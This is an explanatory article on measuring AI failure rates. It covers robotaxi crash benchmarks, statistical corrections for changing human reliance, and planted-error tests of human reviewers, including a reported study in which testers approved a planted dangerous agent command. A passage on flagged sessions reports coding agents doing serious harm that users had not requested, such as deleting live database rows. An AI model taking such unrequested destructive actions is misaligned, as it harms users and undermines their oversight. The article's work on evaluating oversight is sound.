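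Tokens are probably the worst choice for tracking reliability. Reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for small gains in performance. If a new model used ten times as many tokens per answer and gave wrong answers just as often, failures per token would fall by 90%. Google's token total also includes text that its AI generates for ordinary web searches, whether or not the user wanted it.

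**Spending** leaves out free use and the models that companies run themselves. It can also understate growth in use, because a dollar buys more when prices fall. Business spending on access to leading models grew 25-fold from 2023 to 2025, while relevant cases in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, so cases per dollar fell by 91%. But most of the cases involve consumers, whose use is not counted in business spending. Cases per dollar could therefore have fallen simply because companies adopted AI faster than households did.

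The number of tasks is the closest measure of how many opportunities an AI had to fail, but the size of a task changes over time. If programmers used to make ten requests to finish a job and now delegate the whole job at once, failures per task can rise tenfold with no increase in failures per job. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Task counts from different years are therefore comparable only if they also include the size of the tasks, such as how long a skilled person would need to do them.

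A good unit for measuring use depends on the harm. For wrong drug doses, it would be the number of questions about doses, ideally counting only those whose answers someone acted on. Companies rarely publish such specific figures. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should at least base premiums on a customer's volume of AI use as well as its revenue or headcount. They have anecdotal evidence that use changes abruptly when a company moves from a pilot to full production, which would not show up in revenue or headcount.

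### Matching driverless cars with human drivers

Researchers who study driverless cars can measure exposure in miles, so they spend most of their effort finding a fair human crash rate for comparison. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) works through the main choices for Waymo and shows how much each one matters.

Comparisons of incident rates can also mislead when the numerators use different units. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. A robotaxi company counts every time one of its cars crashes, so the human rate should also count vehicles. Several earlier studies counted crashes instead, which made human drivers look much safer than they were. Counting vehicles makes the human rate 78% higher.

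Scanlon and colleagues excluded motorways because Waymo's service then ran only on ordinary streets. They also excluded lorries and motorcycles. Nationally, passenger cars crashed 19% more often per mile on ordinary streets than on all roads. In San Francisco, the difference was 33%. Location made the largest difference. After correction for unreported crashes, San Francisco's drivers had 5.82 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.76 nationally.

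That correction uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so dividing the reported count by 0.68 raises it by 47%. The correction is far less certain for minor crashes. One source estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported, while another estimates 84%. The first estimate gives a national rate of 8.9 crashes of all kinds per million miles, and the second gives 19.8. A fleet with 8.9 crashes per million miles would therefore match the human rate under the first estimate but be 55% below it under the second. For this reason, Scanlon and colleagues recommend comparing serious crashes, which people are more likely to report.

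Waymo now also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive within each city. If they do more of their driving in a dense district where people crash often, that district counts for more. Over 271 million miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the benchmark, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of the difference. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent, with no such correction.

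The city matters as much in these figures as in the earlier ones. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local benchmark, but the same rate would be only 66% below the benchmark for Phoenix, where people crash much less. Motorway crash rates also vary by city. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found that human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million motorway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. A single national benchmark would make a robotaxi company that started on Phoenix's motorways look safer than it is.

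In IIHS's own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, rather than by adding estimated human crashes. They started with 1,692 reports filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. They then read the description of each remaining incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

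They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The margin of error for that reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants to injure. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only two Waymo crashes.

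In both studies, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but the estimated human crash rates are very different. In San Francisco, the human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. More of it probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. The reduction in injury crashes is 76% with the IIHS benchmark and 90% with Waymo's. The benchmarks don't explain all of this difference, because the studies also cover different periods and count Waymo's crashes differently.

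Crash rates are higher late at night, but neither comparison adjusts for time of day because public mileage figures for human drivers are yearly averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving at night, these comparisons understate its advantage, but IIHS couldn't check this because it had no mileage by time of day.

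The rarest outcomes take far more driving to measure. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many miles a fleet needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A fleet with half the human rate of serious-injury crashes needs about 240 million miles. For fatal crashes, it needs about 1.45 billion miles if its rate is half the human rate, or 340 million if its rate is 90% lower. Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to establish a large reduction in serious injuries, but not yet in deaths unless its cars prevent nearly all of them.

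### Removing the driver but not the choice of roads

The crash record of Tesla's driver assistance depends on which miles owners choose to use it for and how many of its failures they catch. A Waymo has no one at the wheel, so riders who grow complacent and look at their phones don't make a crash more likely. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the absence of a driver lets researchers assess the system without the confounding effect of a person who can take control.

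Robotaxis may still get some human help. Waymo's staff can advise its cars remotely, and NHTSA's data don't distinguish such advice from remote driving. Other road users also brake or swerve to avoid robotaxis. But passengers' growing trust in the cars is unlikely to change either kind of help much.

Waymo, rather than a car's owner, chooses the cities and streets where its cars drive. It can expand as it grows more confident, much as a driver might start using FSD in town. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. By the time of a June 2026 update, Waymo had connected its service areas around San Francisco, added airports, and driven enough in Atlanta to report statistically significant results there.

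A human benchmark matched to where a robotaxi drives handles expansion into new areas better than a simple trend in its crash rate. Suppose a company's robotaxis have 0.5 crashes per million miles in quiet suburbs, where human drivers have 2, and 1.5 in a busy city centre, where human drivers have 6. The company moves from driving only in the suburbs to splitting its miles equally between the two areas. Its overall crash rate doubles from 0.5 to 1, although its rate in each area is unchanged. The matched human rate also doubles, from 2 to 4, so the robotaxis' crash rate is still 75% lower.

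Matching can't extend the result to places where the company hasn't driven. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, so its record is a poor guide to how its cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

### A 40% fall that depended on missing miles

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies release little or none, so Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Waymo. A US government claim about Tesla illustrates the problems incomplete mileage data can cause.

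In January 2017, NHTSA closed an investigation into Autopilot that it had opened after a fatal crash. It reported that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Teslas received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The comparison looked well matched because it used the same cars before and after the update.

Quality Control Systems, an American research firm, sued for the data and published its own analysis in 2019. It found that the odometer reading when Autosteer was installed seemed to be available for fewer than half of the 43,781 cars. The rest had some miles that could have been driven before or after installation, and NHTSA left those miles out. The missing miles were concentrated among cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer.

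Suppose a group of cars has 10 crashes in the 10 million miles before an update and 10 in the 10 million miles after it, so the update made no difference. If the records omit 4 million of the earlier miles but include all the crashes, the earlier rate becomes 10 in 6 million, or 1.67 per million. The later rate is still 1 per million, so the update appears to have prevented 40% of crashes.

In the 5,714 cars with apparently exact mileage for both periods, Quality Control Systems found that the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. This is poor evidence that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars were only 13% of the total and may have been unusual, and the firm doubted whether the data were reliable. But the result means that the 40% claim came from the treatment of missing miles.

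Complete mileage data still wouldn't have shown the effect of using Autosteer, because NHTSA compared driving before and after installation, whether or not drivers had switched the system on. In 2018 the agency said it had not assessed the technology's effectiveness.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

Companies and regulators often collect data for one purpose and then use them for another. California, for example, required companies testing driverless cars to report how often the self-driving system disengaged. These reports help describe a company's testing, but they can't be used to rank companies, because one may test on empty suburban roads and another in a city centre. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that researchers should start with the claim they want to make, rather than whatever data exist, and work out what evidence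 it needs.

They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. It has five parts, which can be applied to a claim that one chatbot gives safer advice about medicines than another:

- **What the measure represents.** Complaints about wrong doses are a measure of safety only if they rise and fall with the number of dangerous answers.
- **Exposure.** Both chatbots need a count of questions about medicines, since their total users may ask about quite different things.
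- **Conditions of use.** If nurses mostly use one chatbot and patients the other, the claim has to be limited to each group or the groups have to be matched.
- **How failures enter the data.** A company that searches its logs for dangerous answers will find more than one that waits for complaints.
- **Who controls the evidence.** Readers need to know who supplied the data, who chose the comparison and whether anyone independent can repeat it.

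The last condition is hard to meet because the company that runs a system usually has the best data and also an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude companies, since outsiders often can't calculate exposure without them. They suggest outside audits, controlled access to the data, and openness about definitions and methods. Waymo partly does this by publishing its mileage and the identification numbers of the crashes it counts. This let IIHS select crashes by its own rules, though it still had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

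Lin and colleagues also recommend planning the measurements before release, because exposure data may be impossible to recover later, as with Tesla's missing odometer readings.

Their proposal is conceptual and doesn't specify how close a match has to be. It also has no separate condition for how carefully people check a system's output, so anyone making a claim has to say whether it concerns the tool alone or the tool together with its users. In the example of the two chatbots, suppose the nurses using each one ask the same questions and report every patient who is harmed. One chatbot could still be linked to fewer harmed patients because its users' hospital makes them confirm each dose with a pharmacist, even if its answers are wrong more often.

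## Statistical methods for reliance that changes over time

Matching by place or task makes two groups more alike, but it doesn't account for users who check the tool more or less depending on how it has performed. Their checking then affects what goes wrong next. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study drugs, because doctors change a patient's treatment as the patient gets better or worse. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) proposed a solution that gives some records more weight than others.

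### Weighting in a single period

Suppose a company wants to know how much more harm its coding assistant does when users check its work lightly instead of fully. Users lightly checked 800 of the 1,000 hard sessions in the company's logs and 200 of the 1,000 easy ones.

| | Sessions | Harm rate | Harmful sessions | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
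| Hard, light checking | 800 | 10% | 80 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Easy, light checking | 200 | 2% | 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Hard, full checking | 200 | 5% | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Easy, full checking | 800 | 1% | 8 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 10 |

Without weights, 84 of the 1,000 lightly checked sessions resulted in harm, compared with 18 of the 1,000 fully checked ones. The crude risk ratio is 4.7, although light checking only doubles the risk on each kind of task. The crude ratio is higher because hard sessions make up most of the lightly checked group.

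Each session's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a session of its kind received the level of checking it did. Users checked 20% of easy sessions lightly, so each lightly checked easy session counts five times. The weighted data resemble a population in which every session happened twice, once with light checking and once with full. In that population, the harm rate is 120 in 2,000 (6%) with light checking and 60 in 2,000 (3%) with full checking, a ratio of 2.

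Ordinary adjustment would have worked just as well here, since comparing sessions of the same difficulty also gives 2. Weighting becomes necessary when users change their checking in response to earlier results.

### When past failures change present checking

Suppose 2,000 software teams use the assistant for two months. In the first month, half check lightly and half check fully, and the two halves are otherwise alike. By the end of that month, a serious bug has turned up in 40% of the teams that checked lightly and 20% of those that checked fully.

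A bug makes teams wary, so only 20% of teams that had one check lightly in the second month, compared with 80% of the others. The bug also leaves their code worse. Among teams that had a bug, 20% of those that check lightly in the second month are harmed that month, compared with 10% of those that check fully. For teams without a bug, the rates are 5% and 2.5%.

| Checking in both months | Bug in month 1 | Teams | Teams harmed in month 2 | Weight | Weighted teams | Weighted teams harmed |
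|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Yes | 80 | 16 | 10 | 800 | 160 |
| Light | No | 480 | 24 | 2.5 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Full | Yes | 160 | 16 | 2.5 | 400 | 40 |
| Full | No | 160 | 4 | 10 | 1,600 | 40 |

A crude comparison of teams that kept the same habit makes checking look as if it has almost no effect. Harm occurred in 7.1% of the teams that always checked lightly and 6.3% of those that always checked fully, a ratio of 1.1. Most light checkers who had a bug started checking carefully, so the teams that stayed light were mainly those whose first month had gone well.

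Adjusting for the bug raises the ratio to 2. This is still too low because the adjustment treats the bug as a background condition, even though light checking caused many of the bugs. If all 2,000 teams had checked lightly in both months, 11% would have suffered harm in the second month, compared with 4% if all had checked fully, so the true ratio is 2.75.

Weighting gives the right answer because it uses the bug only to calculate how likely each team's level of checking was. A team had a 50% chance of checking lightly in the first month and, after a bug, a 20% chance in the second. The chance of both is 10%, so a team that did both gets a weight of 1/0.10, or 10. The weighted harm rates are 11% (220 in 2,000) and 4% (80 in 2,000).

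Ordinary adjustment can also create a false link between checking and later harm. A bug that appears despite full checking suggests fragile code, while a bug after light checking may be an ordinary error that nobody looked for. Among teams with a bug, those that checked fully will therefore tend to have worse code, and their checking can appear to have caused the later harm. Robins and colleagues note that this bias can arise even when the treatment has no effect.

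The correction can be large. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 men with HIV, of whom 1,296 started taking the drug zidovudine and 750 died. The death rate among men on the drug was 3.6 times the rate among the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start lowered this ratio to 2.3. But doctors tended to prescribe the drug as patients' immune cell counts fell, and the drug also affected those counts. Weighting the data to account for the changing counts lowered the ratio to 0.7, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 1.0, so the drug appeared to prevent deaths.

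Weights can grow very large over many periods. A user who made a choice with a 20% chance six months in a row would have a weight of 15,625 and could dominate the result. Analysts therefore usually replace the 1 on top of the fraction with the probability of the user's choices given only their earlier choices. In the HIV data, the estimate was nearly the same without this replacement, but the margin of error was 30% wider.

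### Where weighting breaks down

A weight is 1 divided by a probability, so the method fails when that probability is zero. If users had checked all 1,000 easy sessions lightly, the logs would contain no data on full checking for easy tasks. A single fully checked session wouldn't help much, because it would have a weight of 1,000 and the estimated harm rate for full checking on easy tasks would be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that session ended in harm.

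Robins and colleagues warn against using the method in such cases. One of their examples is a study of a factory chemical, in which employees who are off work can't be exposed. A default setting in an AI tool, or users' trust in the tool, can have the same effect. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) that the problem becomes more likely as a medical algorithm becomes more accurate. If doctors treat every patient it flags, nobody can observe what happens to flagged patients without treatment. An analyst can still draw conclusions about the kinds of task where some users check fully and others don't, but these may be the tasks where people trust the tool least.

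The method also requires a record of everything that affects both checking and harm. If the company's logs didn't distinguish hard sessions from easy ones, it would know only that users checked half of all sessions lightly. Every session would therefore have a weight of 2, and the weighted ratio would be 4.7, the same as the crude ratio.

Logs rarely record what users believed. A programmer may check a session closely because something about the request seems dangerous, but the log will record only the check. If such suspicions are often right, closely checked sessions will be riskier than less closely checked ones that otherwise look the same in the log, and checking will seem less useful than it is. General trust in the tool causes the same problem if it affects both which tasks people hand over and how they check the results.

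With gaps like these, no method gives an unbiased answer without strong extra assumptions. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, doubt that hospitals could estimate the weights accurately, because it is hard to anticipate how doctors' trust in an algorithm will change. Companies could fill part of the gap by asking users at randomly chosen moments how confident they are in the model, although people's stated opinions of a model don't always match how they treat its advice.

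### Comparing users with themselves

Another approach is to compare each user with themselves at different times. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as skill or profession, even if nobody recorded it.

A case-crossover study includes only people who had an incident, and compares what each person was doing just before the incident with what they were doing at an earlier time. In a well-known 1997 study, Redelmeier and Tibshirani used the phone records of 699 drivers who had been in collisions, and estimated that using a mobile phone made a collision about four times as likely.

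A similar study of an AI tool would ask users who suffered a harmful failure how they checked the tool's work in the week of the failure and in an earlier week. The estimated risk ratio is the number who checked lightly only in the week of the failure, divided by the number who did so only in the earlier week. Users who checked the same way in both weeks do not affect the estimate.

Growing trust alone can produce a large ratio. Suppose light checking has no effect on harm, but the share of users who check lightly rises from 30% in the earlier week to 50% in the later one. If each user's habits in the two weeks are independent, out of 100 users, 35 will have checked lightly only in the later week and 15 only in the earlier one. Light checking would appear to more than double the risk, because the ratio of 35 to 15 is about 2.3.

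Choosing a comparison week after the failure could make the distortion worse, because the failure changes users' behaviour. If only 10% of these users check lightly afterwards, the numbers become 45 and 5, and the risk appears nine times as high.

Researchers can try to remove the drift by measuring it in users who had no failure. This works if trust grows at the same rate in both groups, but users who have had no bad experiences may come to trust the tool faster. If the share of them who check lightly rose from 30% to 60%, drift alone would produce a ratio of 3.5. Dividing the ratio of 2.3 for users who had a failure by 3.5 gives about 0.7, so light checking would appear to prevent harm.

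A self-controlled case series includes only people who had an incident and compares how often incidents happened in different periods of each person's history, such as weeks of light and full checking. The standard form assumes that an incident doesn't change the person's later exposure. Reliance on AI tools violates this assumption badly. If users check lightly until their first harmful failure and then check everything, a study of first failures will find all of them in periods of light checking, even if checking has no effect on failures.

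These designs are better suited to studying brief influences, such as tiredness or a deadline. Comparing the same programmer at 10 am and 4 pm leaves little time for trust in the tool to drift, unless the tool fails badly between the two times.

### Incidents missing from the data

All of these methods assume that the data include every harmful failure or a representative sample of them, but most harmful failures probably never reach a database. Analysts can sometimes calculate how much the missing failures could change a result.

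Srivastava and Sah suggest using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which give the full range of values consistent with the data. For example, suppose a database has 100 incidents from 100,000 fully automated sessions and 50 from 100,000 sessions with human review, so the reported ratio is 2. If the database could contain anywhere from half to all of the incidents in each group, the true ratio is between 1 and 4. If it could contain as few as 6%, the share of drug side effects that reached regulators in the median study, the true ratio is between 0.12 and 33.

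The range is so wide because the reporting rate may differ between the groups, which is likely when one has a reviewer whose job is to notice failures.

Researchers can estimate the total number of errors from two overlapping sources. Suppose patients' complaints reveal 200 harmful errors by a hospital's AI system, an audit of medical records finds 150, and 30 errors appear in both. The audit found 30 of the 200 errors that patients complained about, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all harmful errors, there were 150 / 0.15, or 1,000. The two sources together contain 320 different errors, so 680 would be missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

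The estimate is too low if an error that appears in one source is more likely to appear in the other. This would be a serious problem for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, since both depend mainly on news stories. Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If the hospital failed to recognise half of the 30 shared errors as the same events, its estimate would double to 2,000.

Capture-recapture also can't count errors that neither source could have found. If there were another 1,000 errors that no patient could have noticed and no record could have mentioned, the estimate would still be 1,000. As staff and patients question the system less, more errors may become impossible for either source to find, so the estimated total could fall while the real total rises.

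### Hidden differences and the E-value

An analyst can also ask how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple measure of this called the E-value. Suppose a hidden factor is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and makes the outcome *b* times as likely. It can change the risk ratio by a factor of at most

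ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength needed if *a* and *b* are equal. Setting both to E and the formula equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, which has the solution

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

In one example, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those fed only breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for income and education, but not for smoking. The E-value is about 7.2. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, it could reduce the ratio only to about 2.4.

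#### Anthropic's flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of coding agent sessions in which users approved the agent's actions manually with sessions in which an automated check reviewed them. The company used only sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

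Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. The ratio is about 2.6 and the E-value about 4.7. A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it was 4.7 times as common in manual sessions and made serious harm 4.7 times as likely. If either number were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

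Access to a live system is an obvious candidate for a confounder strong enough to explain the observed ratio, even with an E-value of 4.7. An agent can do serious damage to a live system much more easily than to a test project, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Suppose this access made serious harm 20 times as likely, and half of the manual sessions had it but only 15% of the automatic ones. That difference alone would produce a ratio of about 2.7.

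"Manual approval" may also include many actions that nobody approved individually. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt for approval, and many of those rules allowed practically anything. The comparison may therefore be weaker evidence about careful human review than readers would expect from its label.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020) recommends naming likely hidden factors, comparing the E-value with known effects, and reporting it for the margin of error as well as for the main estimate. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the E-value for the margin of error. With 1,000 sessions in each group, the lower limit of the ratio would be about 1.7 and its E-value about 2.7. With 200 in each, the range would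 include 1, which means no difference, so the E-value would be 1.

#### Why flagging is a separate problem

The E-value covers only hidden differences between the groups. VanderWeele and Ding list selection bias, measurement error and missing data as separate concerns. Selection bias is a particular concern here because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged.

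Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automatic ones, 63 in each group did serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all of those. If they also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless automatic ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 63 in 1,000 for manual and 63 in 2,625 for automatic. These match the published 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two methods are equally safe in this example. Automatic sessions could get more false flags if they run longer and contain more commands that might trigger one.

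The bias could also go the other way. If the safety systems flagged only 500 of the automatic sessions, 2.4% of those would be 12 harmful sessions, and automatic review would be more than five times as safe.

*Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* (2023) explains Smith and VanderWeele's bounds for selection bias. Using them requires an estimate of how strongly some common cause affects both selection and the outcome, and only Anthropic has the data to make that estimate for these sessions. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty more directly by publishing the total number of sessions in each group and grading a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. Its controlled study of planted dangerous commands, in the same report, avoids the flagging problem.

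### Prediction models that change their own results

Reliance can also distort a tool's measured accuracy. When a hospital's AI model predicts that a patient will go into septic shock, doctors may treat the patient early and prevent it. The prediction then looks like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a "victim of its own success".

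Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would go into shock. The model is therefore right about 60% of the patients it flags, and it finds 75% of all cases. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. In the hospital's records, the model now appears to have been right about only 20% of flagged patients and to have found only half of the cases.

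If doctors lose trust in the model because of these figures and prevent only 20 cases, its apparent accuracy among flagged patients rises to 40%. The figure rises because doctors act on fewer warnings and more patients go into shock. Heavier reliance on a chatbot usually adds incidents to the record, but with a warning system it can prevent the events that would have confirmed the system's predictions.

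Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% too low, and that of cases found was about 40% too low.

The correction adds back the cases that treatment prevented. In the example, doctors treated 100 extra patients and lowered their risk by 40 percentage points, so treatment prevented 40 cases. Adding those to the 20 that occurred gives the true figure of 60. The correction worked well in the simulations, but the hospital needs a good estimate of how much the treatment helps. That again requires a record of everything that affects both treatment and outcome. The method also assumes that doctors respond only to alerts and that the model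 makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient.

Doctors' trust in a model can also delay the discovery that it has got worse. In their 2022 simulations, Feng and colleagues monitored the model using only untreated patients, because treatment couldn't have changed those patients' outcomes. When the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, excessive trust delayed the alarm substantially, because doctors had treated nearly all of those patients and few remained in the data. When errors grew just as much among low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

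A 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues compares ways to monitor a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Monitoring that ignored how doctors responded to the model raised alarms erratically, sometimes very fast and sometimes among the slowest. The most sensitive method used separate predictions for each patient with and without a follow-up appointment. It checked the prediction for the option the patient received and looked for groups in which the model was overconfident. This method doesn't require similar patients to have received both options, but it can still give wrong results if doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices.

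Conversely, a harmful model can look accurate because decisions based on its predictions help cause the outcomes it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses an artificial lung machine to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if better machines could now save some of them.

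*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between high and low risk after hospitals adopt it. It also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones before and after adoption, the model is useless for treatment decisions because it hasn't changed what happens to patients. If a model stays as accurate as before, the hospital should therefore check whether doctors are using it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations, since a fall in measured accuracy could be a good sign if doctors follow most of the recommendations.

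## Experiments with random assignment and planted errors

Weighting and similar corrections require a record of why users checked some outputs closely and others hardly at all, and logs rarely contain one. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling part of the process. They can plant errors and count how many of them users catch, or randomly choose which users get a tool or setting.

### False threats in airport baggage

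Airport security officers search X-ray images for bombs and guns but almost never see a real one, so real cases can't show how many an officer would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea back at least to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

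The software typically adds a false threat to 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was false. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. The hit rate is the share of false threats that officers report, and it corresponds to the catch rate, c, for an AI tool's failures. The airport knows how many threats it inserted, but readers of an incident database don't know how many failures occurred.

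Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their bags. Officers with higher hit rates on the false threats were more likely to find the real items, so the hit rate measures a relevant skill. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the false threats.

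Some false threats are too easy to detect because they look unrealistic, and officers who learn to spot the flaws can raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 images from an airport where the hit rate was 88%. The officers judged about a third of the images unrealistic, for example because an item seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

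Hit rates rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. The officers may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise images they had seen before, and the data don't show which. A company that keeps reusing the same planted errors could record a rising catch rate while its staff miss as many new errors as ever.

Measuring one person's catch rate also takes many planted errors. An officer who detects 85% of threats in the long run could, by chance alone, score anywhere from about 78% to 92% on 100 images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per officer in six months were enough for a rough comparison between officers, but basing personal consequences on the comparison required considerably more. The number of images needed to distinguish officers equally well rose from 93 in the first six months of the study to 189 in the last six,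 as scores bunched together near the maximum.

Planted errors change the behaviour they measure, because people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. Airports want this effect, but it means the measured catch rate is too high to apply to workplaces that don't plant errors. If a company plants errors in 3% of an AI tool's outputs and real errors occur in 0.1%, its users will probably catch a smaller share of the real ones once the planting stops. Planting errors in only 0.1% of outputs would reduce this problem, but a user who reviews 50 outputs a day would then need 2,000 working days to see 100 of them. At such low rates, a company can measure the catch rate of a large group but not of any one person.

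### One dangerous command

Anthropic used a planted error in 2026 to measure how well people review a coding agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment where the agent asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when the tester approved the request.

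Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline would increase harm less than it might seem, because testers caught so few commands at the start. The share of dangerous commands that got through rose by about a seventh, from 83% to 95%.

The decline fits laboratory research on complacency, but it may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Suppose careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 4%, however many prompts they have seen. If the two groups are equally common among those who see the command early, 17% of them catch it. If hasty testers get through many more prompts and make up 96% of those who see the command late, the late rate is about 5%, even though nobody's attention has changed. The vendor could rule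 this out by randomizing where the command appears and comparing only testers who completed the same number of prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted something, so they were probably less careful than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and that may have made them more careful.

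Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results could mean that every tester had a one-in-seven chance of catching it, or that one tester in seven would have caught any such command. An employer could choose better reviewers only in the second case. The study also covered only one kind of review. Anthropic's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they may catch many more mistakes in plans.

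Anthropic published these results when it made automated review the default, a decision that a low human catch rate helps to justify. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, still found the problem believable and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" (Willison, 2026), though his informed opinion does not replicate the result. The exact figure may not apply to ordinary users, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about six in ten.

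### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment, tested whether people check more carefully after they see a tool fail. It gave 36 people six programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, a coding agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed an automatic check for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The code with the silent defect passed the check, so participants could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

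Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. They then saw how their solutions had performed and fixed 51% in the second round, although practice may explain some of the improvement. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, so a survey of confidence would have been a poor substitute for planting defects.

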